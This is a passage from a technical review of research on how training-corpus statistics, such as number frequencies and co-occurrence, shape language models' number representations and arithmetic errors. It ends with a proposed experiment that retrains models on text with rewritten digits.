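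Pruning by digit selectivity would probably miss frequency neurons. All ten digits are common tokens, so a neuron that promotes common tokens would rank them all fairly high and have a low selectivity score for each. Shao and colleagues may therefore have removed neurons specific to 1 but left a general preference for common tokens in place. Researchers could test this by switching off frequency neurons during arithmetic and counting how many wrong answers become right and how many right answers become wrong. Neither Stolfo and colleagues nor Kobayashi and colleagues measured digits separately or tested arithmetic.

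### Is 9.11 larger than 9.8?

A number's associations can matter more than how common its digits are. For example, several chat models have made the well-known error of claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. In 2024 the AI research lab Transluce suppressed neurons tied to dates and Bible verses in a Llama model, and the model then gave the right answer. These associations may have caused the error, since 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. If so, the error comes from the contexts in which 9.11 appears in the training text, not from how common the digit 1 is.

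Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, repaired the same error in Llama 3.1 8B at a different place in the network. The model was always wrong when the prompt used a question-and-answer format and always right when the same question came in a simpler format. Sandoval copied the attention output of layer 10 from a simple-format run into a question-and-answer run, and the model answered correctly. Copying in the opposite direction produced the error. The same procedure in layer 9 or 11 did not work.

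Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times but always selected the most probable token at each step, so repeating an identical prompt adds little new evidence. Other pairs of numbers provide a better check.

| Numbers compared | Simple format | Question-and-answer format | Effect of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | Corrects the answer |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | Not needed |
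| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | None |

The repair worked for only one of the two pairs the model got wrong, so it may be specific to 9.8 and 9.11. The other results also count against digit frequency as the main cause. A constant preference for 1s would be present in both formats, but only one format produced the error, and the model compared 8.7 with 8.12 correctly in both. A preference that depends on context could still contribute, for example if a question-and-answer prompt makes the model treat 9.11 more like a date or a verse.

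The date neurons and the layer-10 attention could be parts of one process, in which attention brings in the prompt's format and later neurons then process the numbers as dates. Or each could affect the answer independently. Researchers could test this by repairing the layer-10 attention and checking whether the date and Bible neurons become less active.

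## What models retrained on altered number statistics learn about numbers

Retraining a model on altered text can show whether the corpus shapes its weights, which pruning cannot. Fu and colleagues did this to study the wave-like patterns in number embeddings that models use to add. They trained the same network on several versions of the same web pages, removing a different kind of information about numbers each time.

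### Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10

Round numbers are more common in text than their neighbours, so number frequencies already have a period of 10, meaning that the pattern repeats every ten numbers.

A Fourier transform measures how closely a list of values follows a wave of a given period. Suppose a short text contains 0 and 10 five times each and every other number from 0 to 19 once. The wave's height ranges from −1 to 1. We multiply each number's count by the wave's height at that number and add up the results.

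| Period of the wave | Height at 0 | Height at 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Each wave is above zero as much as it is below, so counting every number once gives a total of zero. Only the four extra occurrences each of 0 and 10 affect the total. Waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2 peak at both numbers, so the total for each is 8. The wave with a period of 4 peaks at 0 and is at its lowest at 10, so the extras cancel out. A plot of the totals would have tall spikes at periods of 10, 5 and 2.

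The same calculation works for embeddings, which have many values per number:

power at period T = (1/N) × ‖Σ e(n) × exp(−2πin/T)‖²

Here e(n) is the embedding of the number n, and N is 1,000 for the numbers from 0 to 999. The exponential combines a cosine and a sine wave, so the positions of the peaks do not matter. Fu and colleagues found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. The raw number frequencies also had these spikes.

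### Reading the last digit from an embedding

A spike at 10 does not guarantee that a model can tell which numbers end in the same digit. The last digit is the remainder after division by 10, and a model needs it for the units column of a sum. Fu and colleagues tested for it with a linear probe, which scores each possible remainder by adding up weighted embedding values and picks the highest. They then corrected the probe's accuracy for guessing:

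κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

T is the number of possible remainders, so κ is 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe.

They proved that no linear probe can beat guessing if an embedding has no power at period T or at the shorter periods that divide T evenly. But however much power there is, the embeddings can be arranged so that the best linear probe barely beats guessing. A spike is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to work well.

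The proof of the second part uses embeddings with a single value:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

Suppose a model places each number on a line at A times its last digit plus B times the number formed by its other digits, with A equal to 1. If B is 0.001, then 7, 17 and 997 sit at 7, 7.001 and 7.099, and all the numbers ending in 7 form a tight group. If B is 6, 17 moves to 13 and 11 lands on the same point as 7, so numbers with different last digits overlap along the whole line. The Fourier power at period 10 is the same in both cases, because changing B shifts the average position of each group of numbers with the same last digit by the same amount. When B is above 9, the best linear probe gets at most 10.9% of the last digits right, compared with 10% by guessing.

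Trained networks can have the same problem. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, on the same data as a transformer. Its embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's, but the probe could not recover any remainder from them. Their spikes closely resembled those in the raw frequencies, so the LSTM had probably learned little about numbers beyond how common they are. Adding shortcuts between layers, like those in a transformer, raised κ for the last digit from chance to 39%.

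### Removing information from the text

For the main experiments, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using Llama 3's three-digit tokenizer.

One version of the text replaced every number with a random draw from the overall number frequencies, so each number remained as common as before but was no longer related to the words or numbers around it. Another version kept the words in place and inserted a run of numbers from other documents, so the numbers still followed one another naturally but no longer matched the text.

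The other experiments left the text unchanged but limited how much of it the model could use at once. Some divided the text into segments with at most one, two or eight numbers each, so that numbers in different segments could not interact. Others cut the context from the usual 1,024 tokens to between 2 and 64.

| Training condition | κ for the last digit | Last digits the probe got right |
|---|---|---|
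| Original text | 85.4% | 87% |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2% | 79% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% | 75% |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0% | 58% |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7% | 57% |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4% | 53% |
| One number per segment | 45.0% | 51% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% | 47% |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8% | 36% |
| Numbers drawn at random | about 0% | about 10% |

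All of these models had nearly the same spikes at 2, 5 and 10. The random draws contained no information about numbers except their frequencies, so the spikes in the model trained on them must have come from those frequencies. This is strong evidence that a simple corpus statistic can affect a model's weights.

The usable code for last digits requires co-occurrence, which both surrounding words and nearby numbers provide. Words may help because writers perhaps put "about" before 250 more often than before 253. When each segment contained only one number, leaving words as the only context, the probe still read half of the last digits correctly. Allowing eight numbers per segment brought the result close to that for the original text.

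None of these experiments changed how common each number was. A useful further test would be to train a model on random draws in which every number is equally common. If the frequencies cause the spikes, that model should have none.

The code also represents some remainders much better than others. With the original text, κ was 96.1% for division by 2 and 63.5% for division by 5, but near zero for division by 3, 7 or 9. The last digit determines whether a number is even, while divisibility by 3 depends on all its digits. Larger models learn more of these remainders. For division by 7, Llama 3 8B was still at chance, but DeepSeek-V3 reached 84.4%.

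Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on adding six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The model pretrained on the original text learned much faster than the one pretrained on randomly drawn numbers. Its usable code for numbers may have helped, but the random draws had also removed every correct sum and every sensible quantity from the other model's pretraining text.

### Learning the code from sums alone

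A model can also acquire the code without ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition problems with numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. Each token of the answer then follows the rule

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

where "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1,000. For example, 702 + 455 gives the token 157 and a carry of 1. The model has to compute remainders to get such tokens right, and its embeddings developed nearly perfect codes for division by 2, 5 and 10.

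When the problems were small enough for every number and answer to fit in one token, both this requirement and the code disappeared. The patterns in the embeddings varied with the training method and the random starting values. *Context Staircase* (2026) also found that small models trained on addition developed different patterns from different random starts. Early in training, before any waves appeared, their number embeddings mainly reflected the constant part of a simple statistic about the answers.

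The periods 2, 5 and 10 come from writing numbers in base 10. When Fu and colleagues trained a model on sums in base 15, it learned to separate numbers by their remainders when divided by 3, 5 and 15 instead. A network can therefore learn similar number representations from very different data, so we can't tell from the representations in a finished model which corpus statistic produced them.

### A frequency in the wrong context

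Frequencies can also affect predictions in places where they do not apply. Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, trained small models on the numbers from zero to two million written as words, such as "one hundred and nine". The models had 6.3 million parameters and a vocabulary of 37 tokens. The researchers set each number's probability, so they could compare a model's probabilities with the correct ones, which nobody knows for ordinary English.

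For each pattern of probabilities, they drew a sample equal to 10% of the possible numbers, so the model had to generalise to numbers it had not seen. They measured the remaining mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match.

| How probable each number was | Divergence at the first checkpoint | Divergence after training |
|---|---|---|
| All equally probable | 0.228 | 0.004 |
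| Rising steadily with size | 0.387 | 0.029 |
| Binomial (a narrow peak around one million) | 82.1 | 24.9 |
| A wave with a period of 10 | 0.427 | 0.007 |
| A wave with a period of 3 | 0.688 | 0.732 |

The models learned every pattern except the last, the wave with a period of 3. For the binomial, the model's curve closely followed the correct one, but the result looks poor because this measure heavily penalises errors on numbers whose probability is almost zero. The wave with a period of 10 can be learned from the final word of each number, since "forty seven" and "one hundred and seven" both end in "seven". A period of 3 depends on all the digits, and the model treated the numbers as about equally probable. The small transformers that Fu and colleagues trained on web text had the same difficulty with division by 3.

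Even when all the numbers were equally probable, the models gave too much probability to some of the shortest ones. They overestimated the probability of "one" the most, followed by "one hundred", the other numbers up to ten and the multiples of ten. These are the words and phrases that appear most often inside longer numbers, such as "one million two hundred and six".

The counts in this language show how the error could arise. About 55% of the numbers begin with "one", but only the number 1 ends there. After an initial "one", the model should therefore predict the end of the text about once in 1.1 million cases. Across all positions, however, the end follows "one" about 10% of the time, because of numbers like "forty one". If the model gives the correct prediction a weight of 99.99% and this overall figure a weight of 0.01%, it will make "one" about twelve times too probable.

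The overall figure accurately describes the corpus, but it mostly reflects contexts other than sums. The view that common digits become defaults assumes that digit frequencies in other text similarly affect a model's answers to sums. Ranga and colleagues suggest that a model could likewise answer "yes" too often if most of the questions in its training text had that answer.

Other results from the same study are consistent with a leak. When the researchers trained models on passages of three numbers, a number's probability of starting a passage was about the same whether it had appeared first, second or third in training. But the researchers inferred the bias towards short numbers by comparing two sets of values, not by changing how often "one" appears inside other numbers. The correct probability of "one" was also only one in two million, so a model's probability for it could be many times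 too high without changing a typical answer.

### Symmetry in co-occurrence

Co-occurrence can create orderly representations even when the text never states how the items relate to one another. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out the mathematics for word embedding models, which learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. These models approximate a table with the entries

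M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

P(i) is the frequency of the word i, and P(i, j) is the frequency of i and j appearing together. An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they appear together more often than that.

The theory assumes a symmetry: M depends only on the distance between two items, so January would co-occur with February about as strongly as November does with December. Karkada and colleagues proved that, under this symmetry, the embeddings must consist of waves. A cycle such as the months forms a circle, and an open sequence such as the years forms a curved line with ripples. These predictions matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal states of Gemma 2 2B, for the months and the years from 1700 to 2020. The researchers name number lines as another open sequence but did not test them.

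The months still formed a circle after all co-occurrences between months were removed from the table. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, and together they provide enough information to order the months. Removing one statistic may therefore have little effect if other statistics carry the same information. That could also explain why limiting the context or the quantity of numbers in Fu and colleagues' experiments weakened the code for last digits without eliminating it.

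The theory cannot explain all the results, however. When every number in a text is drawn independently at random, numbers appear together only as often as chance predicts, so all the entries for pairs of numbers are about 0. The theory then predicts no pattern among the numbers, but the transformers still had spikes at 2, 5 and 10. Those spikes reflect frequencies that the formula for M largely cancels out.

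The symmetry assumption may also fit numbers less well than months. It requires 100 and 200 to co-occur as strongly as 101 and 201, but writers use round numbers differently. Wikipedia's many articles about the two world wars also visibly distort the curve for calendar years.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They predicted the arrangement of chord embeddings almost exactly from chord counts in 371 Bach chorales, and also tested months and stars. They did not test numbers either.

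### Imposing a number geometry during training

If a usable code helps a model calculate, supplying the code should speed up learning. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* by adding a second penalty to the usual training loss. The penalty pulls the model's representations of numbers towards a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles for periods of 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000. The penalty compares how the numbers relate to one another in the model with how they relate on the helix.

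The researchers pretrained models on 300 million tokens of web text in which addition problems made up 2%. They applied the penalty only between 5% and 40% of the way through training. They measured accuracy on problems absent from the training data and averaged it over all of training. The penalty raised this average from 18.4% to 69.9% for models with 53 million parameters, and from 24.4% to 77.4% for models with 505 million.

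A helix with the numbers in shuffled positions gave no gain, so the benefit came from putting each number in the right place. The helix also mattered much less when the tokenizer split numbers into single digits. Models with single-digit tokens and no helix reached 90% accuracy about as quickly as the best models with whole-number tokens and a helix. The helix mainly supplies the information that 47 is four tens and seven units, which single-digit tokens already provide.

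Hong and colleagues also tested the distinction between a spike and a usable code by fine-tuning partly trained OLMo 2 models on two-digit addition, using either the full helix or only part of its structure. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

| What the penalty imposed | 1B model after 42 billion tokens | 7B model after 42 billion tokens | 7B model after 84 billion tokens |
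|---|---|---|---|
| The full helix | +29.5 | +10.8 | +9.9 |
| Readable remainders and tens digits, but no particular shape | +7.3 | +4.1 | +4.2 |
| Spikes without readable remainders | −2.4 | −5.4 | −7.7 |

In an intervention, spikes alone did not help, which supports Fu and colleagues' conclusion. Readable remainders gave only 25% to 42% of the benefit, so the rest of the helix's structure also matters. The helix's effect also depends on the operation. When a 7-billion-parameter model learned addition, subtraction and multiplication together, the helix improved addition and subtraction but lowered accuracy on multiplication by 11 to 12 points.

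Another experiment relates more closely to the view that models learn rare numbers less well. Hong and colleagues excluded a set of three-digit numbers from every addition problem, so those numbers appeared only in the web text the model was trained on. Without the helix, the model correctly answered at most about 11% of additions involving excluded numbers between 700 and 999. Placing the embeddings of those numbers on the helix raised accuracy to 99%. When the researchers gave one number another's coordinates, the model usually answered as if the problem contained the other number.

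Like the smaller repair by Kadlčík and colleagues, this shows that correcting embeddings can prevent wrong sums. But Hong and colleagues supplied the positions themselves, so the experiment tests how representations affect errors, not how the corpus shapes representations. The models were also small and trained on little text, and those without the helix narrowed the gap with more training.

### From representations to errors

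The retraining experiments suggest that how well a model learns a number depends on how often the number appears in contexts that provide information about its value, not just on how often it appears. In the text with randomly drawn numbers, 100 was as common as before, yet the embeddings contained no usable code for last digits. Common numbers usually appear in more of these informative contexts, so frequency could predict accuracy without being the direct cause.

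Fu and colleagues averaged their probe results over all numbers from 0 to 999. They did not report whether the probe made more errors on rare numbers such as 863 than on common ones such as 100, though they could test this with their existing models.

Their results also provide little evidence about digit bias. The spikes involve whole-number tokens, while Shao and colleagues analysed first wrong digits only in models with single-digit tokens. A wave with a period of 10 does not by itself make a model write 1 instead of 9. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Ranga and colleagues changed the frequency of a digit and then counted how often it appeared in wrong answers to sums.

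## Whether altering the training text alters a model's answers

The clearest test of whether changing word frequencies changes a model's answers uses the names of countries and people, not digits. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare countries by area or wealth and people by year of birth. They also trained small models on text they had altered to even out how often each name appeared.

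### Three ways to compare France and Brazil

In OLMo 2's corpus, "France" appears about 212 million times and "Brazil" about 67 million times, although Brazil's area is 15 times as large. A model asked which country is larger, France or Brazil, may answer "France" because that name is more common or because it comes first in the question. To answer "Brazil" reliably, the model must have learned something about the two countries' areas.

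Chan and colleagues used a logistic regression to work out which of these strategies best explained a model's choices at each stage of training:

ln(odds of choosing the first country) = b + w₁ × ln(count₁/count₂) + w₂ × ln(area₁/area₂)

The counts cover only the text the model had been trained on up to that point. The constant b measures a preference for the first or second position. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, so a preference for a particular country does not affect b.

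They then removed one term at a time from the regression and measured how much worse it predicted the model's choices. For example, if removing the counts lowered its accuracy by 10 percentage points and removing the areas lowered it by 1, frequency would explain the choices much better than area.

### Frequency, then position, then the right answer

The small models had 163 million parameters and were trained on two passes through about a billion tokens. Models of this size did not learn the comparison from ordinary text alone, so Chan and colleagues added sentences that compared two countries correctly. For each amount of added text, they trained three models with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data.

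| Comparison sentences in the text | Strategies, in order |
|---|---|
| None or 0.01% | Frequency, then position until the end of training |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then the correct comparison from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Frequency, then the correct comparison within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase was almost the same in all four conditions. It peaked at step 200, after about 52 million tokens, and had faded by step 1,000. When the researchers left 4,644 of the 23,220 country pairs out of the added sentences, the model learned to compare the missing pairs about as well as the others, so the models had not simply memorised those sentences.

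#### Making every country equally common

Next, Chan and colleagues kept the share of comparison sentences at 0.1% and changed how often each country appeared. For the ordinary text, they selected passages that mentioned all countries about equally often. The table shows the results for comparisons of area and gross domestic product. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the mentions are spread across countries. It ranges from 0, when all countries are mentioned equally often, to 1, the greatest possible inequality.

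| Ordinary text | Comparison sentences | Gini coefficient | Most mentioned / least mentioned | Frequency phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | Natural frequencies | 0.722 | 6,800 | Strong |
| Natural frequencies | Even | 0.671 | 320 | Strong |
| Even | Natural frequencies | 0.071 | 65 | Weak |
| Even | Even | 0.031 | 11 | Almost absent |

The correct comparison emerged earliest and explained the most choices when both kinds of text were even. For birth years, the comparison sentences mattered more than the ordinary text. The researchers suggest this is because ordinary text mentions people less often than countries.

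The design partly explains why the frequency phase is weaker. A model cannot favour the more common country when all countries are about equally common, so the counts can predict little about its choices. The regression would also miss any remaining preference for France with another cause, such as the length of its name. Using the original counts to predict the retrained models' choices could reveal such a preference.

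The faster learning is more surprising, but it has two possible explanations. The even text removes the very common answers that may become misleading defaults, and it also gives the model many more examples of rare countries, which it may otherwise learn less well. In the natural text, mentions ranged from 26 for the rarest country to 165,998 for the most common, while in the even text almost every country had about 10,000.

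Some of the apparent speed-up may also come from the regression. Larger countries tend to be mentioned more often in natural text, so the counts can partly substitute for the areas when the researchers remove the area term. Area looks more important in even text because the counts can't substitute for it there. Comparing the models' accuracy directly would avoid this problem.

Chan and colleagues note that selecting passages also changed the subject matter of the text. Evening out the countries meant dropping text about American politics and adding text about topics such as fruit in Madagascar.

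An even distribution can slow early learning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies and found a long plateau before the models began to learn facts about individuals. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, but learning after it was faster when everyone appeared equally often. The best distribution therefore depended on how many people there were and how long training lasted.

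#### The same order in larger models

Chan and colleagues then examined OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on natural text without added comparisons. When comparing countries by area, all four relied first on frequency and then on position. Only the two largest learned the correct comparison, the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion.

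When asked for the smaller country instead of the larger one, a model with some knowledge of the areas should switch its answer, while a model that relies on frequency should still name the more common country. The researchers tested the largest model on nine comparisons, each in both directions. After 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of the 18 cases, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller, older or otherwise lower item.

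The researchers did not alter OLMo 2's corpus, so the order does not show that frequency caused these models' choices. The causal evidence comes from the 163-million-parameter models.

#### A partly sound shortcut

The logarithms of a country's area and its number of mentions have a correlation of 0.62, so choosing the more common country is a reasonable guess. If both logarithms followed a normal distribution, this rule would pick the larger of two random countries with probability

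½ + arcsin(0.62)/π ≈ 0.71

At the first checkpoint for each size, the OLMo 2 models chose correctly between 56% and 67% of the time, which a model could do without learning any areas. The smallest model was right 67% of the time after 5 billion tokens but only 44% after 693 billion, by which point it relied mainly on position. Above-chance accuracy early in training can therefore come from a shortcut that the model later stops using.

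Even after the small models trained on natural frequencies learned the correct comparison, they were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common country. Poor knowledge of rare countries does not easily explain this, because a pair such as France and Luxembourg includes a rare country whichever of the two is the right answer.

Question difficulty might explain some of it, though. Since area and frequency are correlated, pairs in which the more common country is also the larger one will tend to differ more in area. Comparing only pairs with similar differences in area would test this.

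These results make it plausible that digit frequencies also affect a model's answers, but the imbalance among digits is much smaller. The most common country in the natural mixture appeared 6,800 times as often as the rarest, while under Benford's law, numbers start with 1 only 6.6 times as often as with 9.

### Changing the frequencies in a calculation

An earlier experiment did alter numbers, but in arithmetic problems rather than ordinary text. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to find the largest number that divides two others, such as 40 for 160 and 120. For random pairs, the answer is k with probability 6/(π²k²), so 61% of the answers are 1.

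With numbers written in base 10, the models learned to check the final digits for divisibility by 2 and 5. They could not distinguish pairs whose greatest common divisor was 1 from pairs where it was 3, 7 or 9, and they answered 1 for all of them. This is a sensible default because 1 is the right answer for about 84% of random pairs whose greatest common divisor is not a multiple of 2 or 5.

Charton then trained models on problems in which the answers from 1 to 100 were equally common. The model still usually gave all these pairs the same answer, but that answer kept changing. It was 1 after one round of training, split between 11 and 19 after the next, and 73, 7 and 13 after the following three. Accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% in a single round.

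This is strong evidence that the frequency of answers can determine which wrong answer a model gives. It also shows that a procedure and a default can work together, since the divisibility checks narrowed down the possible answers and the frequencies determined which one the model chose. But these were frequencies of answers to the same kind of problem, so the experiment does not show that digits in recipes or dates would have the same effect.

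Models also learned rare answers slowly. In base 30, making all answers equally common in 5% of the training problems let a model learn 25 divisors in 30 rounds of training instead of 250.

Changing the numbers in the training questions had a larger effect. At first, Charton drew them evenly between 1 and a million, so 90% were above 100,000. Drawing them evenly on a logarithmic scale made small numbers much more common and raised the number of correctly predicted divisors in base 10 from 13 to 48 out of 100. The test questions still used numbers drawn evenly between 1 and a million. Charton attributes the gain to easy examples that a model can memorise before it learns harder ones.

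Numbers drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale roughly follow Benford's law, so the training data that improved the models also contained more leading 1s. The improvement probably came from the small numbers rather than the leading 1s. An experiment on digit frequency should therefore keep the lengths of the numbers unchanged.

Making rare cases more common in the training text does not always help. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) trained models on the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers but triples odd numbers and adds 1. The models had trouble with numbers whose binary form ends in a long run of 1s, and such numbers are rare. Making all run lengths equally common lowered accuracy, and a milder adjustment did not improve it, so those errors had a cause other than rarity.

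### Replacing the documents behind an answer

Researchers can test whether co-occurrences in a corpus cause a model's correct answers by removing those co-occurrences and retraining the model. The correlations that Razeghi and colleagues found could not show causation.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested this with trivia questions. They sampled 100 questions from each of several frequency bands and removed every document that mentioned both the subject of one of these questions and its answer, about 30% of the C4 corpus. A 4.8-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining text did much worse than the original on questions that had many such documents before the removal. Both models did poorly on questions that had few.

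#### Repeating a short stretch of training

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, developed a cheaper method that repeats only a short part of training:

1. Choose test questions on which the model's behaviour changes at a particular checkpoint, such as facts it first gets right there.
2. Search the text the model read just before that checkpoint for documents that might have caused the change.
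3. Replace or edit those documents, go back to the previous checkpoint and train on the altered text in the same order.

They applied it to early stages of training in the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, repeating between 150 and 500 steps each time.

The first of their three case studies covered simple facts such as the capital of France. The researchers replaced the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the text. Accuracy on newly learned facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer prevented the models from learning the facts, but it required changing 17% to 44% of the documents.

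Adding documents that mentioned both terms made the models learn some, but not all, of the facts earlier. In all of these experiments, accuracy barely changed on facts the researchers had not targeted.

The second case study tested gender bias. On sentences with two professions and a pronoun, the models were more accurate when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the profession. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced "he" with "she", or the reverse, in documents that mentioned the relevant professions. The bias decreased in both models, although the edits changed less than 1% of the tokens. This case study is the most similar to altering digits, because the researchers changed the frequency of a few common words and left the rest of each document unchanged.

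The third used multiple-choice questions, mostly about science. A keyword search found up to 1,000 documents for each question, and the researchers replaced them with unrelated ones. The last column of the table gives the fall in accuracy as a share of the distance to the baseline.

| Test | Model | Accuracy with original text | Accuracy with altered text | Baseline | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
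| MMLU | 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 26.9% | 22% |
| MMLU | 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 26.9% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA | 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 27.6% | 30% |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 27.6% | 25% |
| SciQ | 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 25.0% | 64% |
| SciQ | 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 25.0% | 54% |

Between a third and nearly four-fifths of the models' advantage over the baseline remained after the edits. One reason may be that the models had already learned something from earlier text, which the researchers left unchanged. Another may be that the searches were imprecise. GPT-5 judged that only 10% to 61% of the documents sampled from the search results contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the search method.

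The original-text column also roughly shows how much training varies by chance. The researchers selected only questions that the original model answered correctly at that checkpoint, so its accuracy on them was 100%. When they repeated the same stretch of training with the same text in the same order, average accuracy was 78% to 90%. They attribute the variation to unavoidable noise from splitting the training across several processors.

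Digits would be harder to study this way because they appear throughout the corpus, whereas a fact may depend on a limited set of documents. If a model has already learned from billions of digits, altering the text for the next few hundred training steps may do little to change its preference, so a clean test should alter the text from the start of training.

### A proposed digit experiment

Shao and colleagues leave experiments that alter the training text to future work. The design proposed below has no results yet. It would train the same network on four versions of one corpus that differ only in their numbers, with each digit as a separate token. The percentages assume that first digits in the original corpus follow Benford's law.

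| Version | Change to each number | Example: 347 | Numbers starting with 1 | Numbers starting with 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | None | 347 | 30.1% | 4.6% |
| Uniform | Move the first digit up by an amount drawn at random for each document, going from 9 back to 1 | 847, if the amount is 5 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Reversed | Replace the first digit d with 10 − d | 747 | 4.6% | 30.1% |
| Shuffled | Swap it with a number from another document | Any other number | 30.1% | 4.6% |

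For a number such as 0.052, the rules apply to the first nonzero digit. The first three versions keep every number the same length, which avoids the problem in Charton's experiment. The shuffled version is a control modelled on the number swaps of Fu and colleagues. It makes numbers wrong for their context without changing how common each digit is.

#### What each view predicts

| View | Uniform | Reversed | Shuffled |
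|---|---|---|---|
| Common digits become defaults | The excess of wrong 1s shrinks or disappears | Too many wrong 9s | Too many wrong 1s, as with natural text |
| Models learn rare numbers less well | Errors depend less on an operand's first digit | More errors with operands starting with 1, fewer with those starting with 9 | More errors with most numbers, because their contexts contain less information |
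| Errors come from procedures and tokenization | No change | No change | No change |
| Preferences come from post-training | The same favourites after the same tuning | The same favourites after the same tuning | The same favourites after the same tuning |

The reversed text provides the strongest test of the default view. Products tend to start with 1 and faulty carries can add extra 1s, but neither would explain a model writing too many 9s after training on recipes and news articles that contained more of them.

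The experiment could also show whether a model wrongly applies the frequencies of first digits to later digits. It leaves second and later digits in the training text unchanged, so an excess of wrong 9s at those positions would suggest that the model does this.

Researchers could repeat the pruning test on each retrained model, pruning random neurons as a control. If the default view is right, switching off the neurons that favour 9 should correct more errors in the model trained on reversed text than in the one trained on natural text.

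#### Rewritten digits make text false

Reversing first digits turns 12 + 13 = 25 into 92 + 93 = 85 and the year 1969 into 9969. A model trained on such text might make more errors because it learned false arithmetic, even if digit frequency had no effect.

Researchers could remove calculations from all four versions and add the same set of correct sums to each, with digits balanced at every position, so that all the models learn arithmetic from the same examples. If the model trained on reversed text still wrote too many wrong 9s, the preference would have to come from the rest of the training text. Searches would miss some calculations, such as totals described in words, so researchers would need to check samples by hand.

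False facts are harder to avoid. Changing numbers by one rule throughout a document at least keeps repeated numbers consistent, so the model can still learn to copy them. Leaving dates and well-known quantities alone would keep more facts true but change the frequencies less. Choosing documents by their digits instead of editing them would introduce no false statements, but it would change the subject matter, as it did when Chan and colleagues evened out the countries.

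The shuffled control helps measure the damage from false facts, although it disrupts more than the reversed text does. A closer control would swap only the first digits between documents. Each number would keep its length and remaining digits, and the overall digit frequencies would stay the same.

The number of added sums also matters. Researchers have no wrong digits to count if the model answers every sum correctly, and they learn little about how a default affects calculation if the model has learned no arithmetic. They could use small trial runs to find the number of added sums that leaves about half the answers wrong.

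#### How many digits and how many models

Suppose a model writes 1 as 12% of its digits on a test where the right share is 10%. If it had no preference, the standard error of the measured share over n independent digits would be

√(0.1 × 0.9 / n) = 0.3/√n

For a difference of 0.02 to equal five standard errors, the standard error, 0.3/√n, must be 0.004. This requires about 5,600 digits, or about 1,400 four-digit answers. The true requirement is larger, because the digits within an answer are not independent. Counting only the first wrong digit of each answer would largely avoid this dependence, but would require about 5,600 wrong answers.

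Comparing two models takes more digits, because both shares are uncertain. To distinguish 12% from 10% at the same standard, each model would need to produce about 12,200 independent digits.

Even a perfect measurement of two models would not show that the text caused the difference between them. Two models trained on the same text with different seeds may also differ. The standard error of the difference between two versions of the text, with S seeds for each, is

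√(2 × (σ² + m²) / S)

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and m is the measurement error for one model. With 5,625 digits, m is 0.4 percentage points. Suppose σ is 1 percentage point, a made-up figure that a pilot study would have to replace.

| Seeds per version | Digits per model | Standard error (points) | Size of a 2-point effect in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,625 | 1.52 | 1.3 |
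| 1 | 562,500 | 1.41 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5,625 | 0.68 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 5,625 | 0.39 | 5.1 |

Training 15 models per version makes the effect clear, but testing each model on a hundred times as many digits barely helps. Using the same seeds across the four versions could reduce the number of models needed, because models with the same starting weights and data order may vary together.

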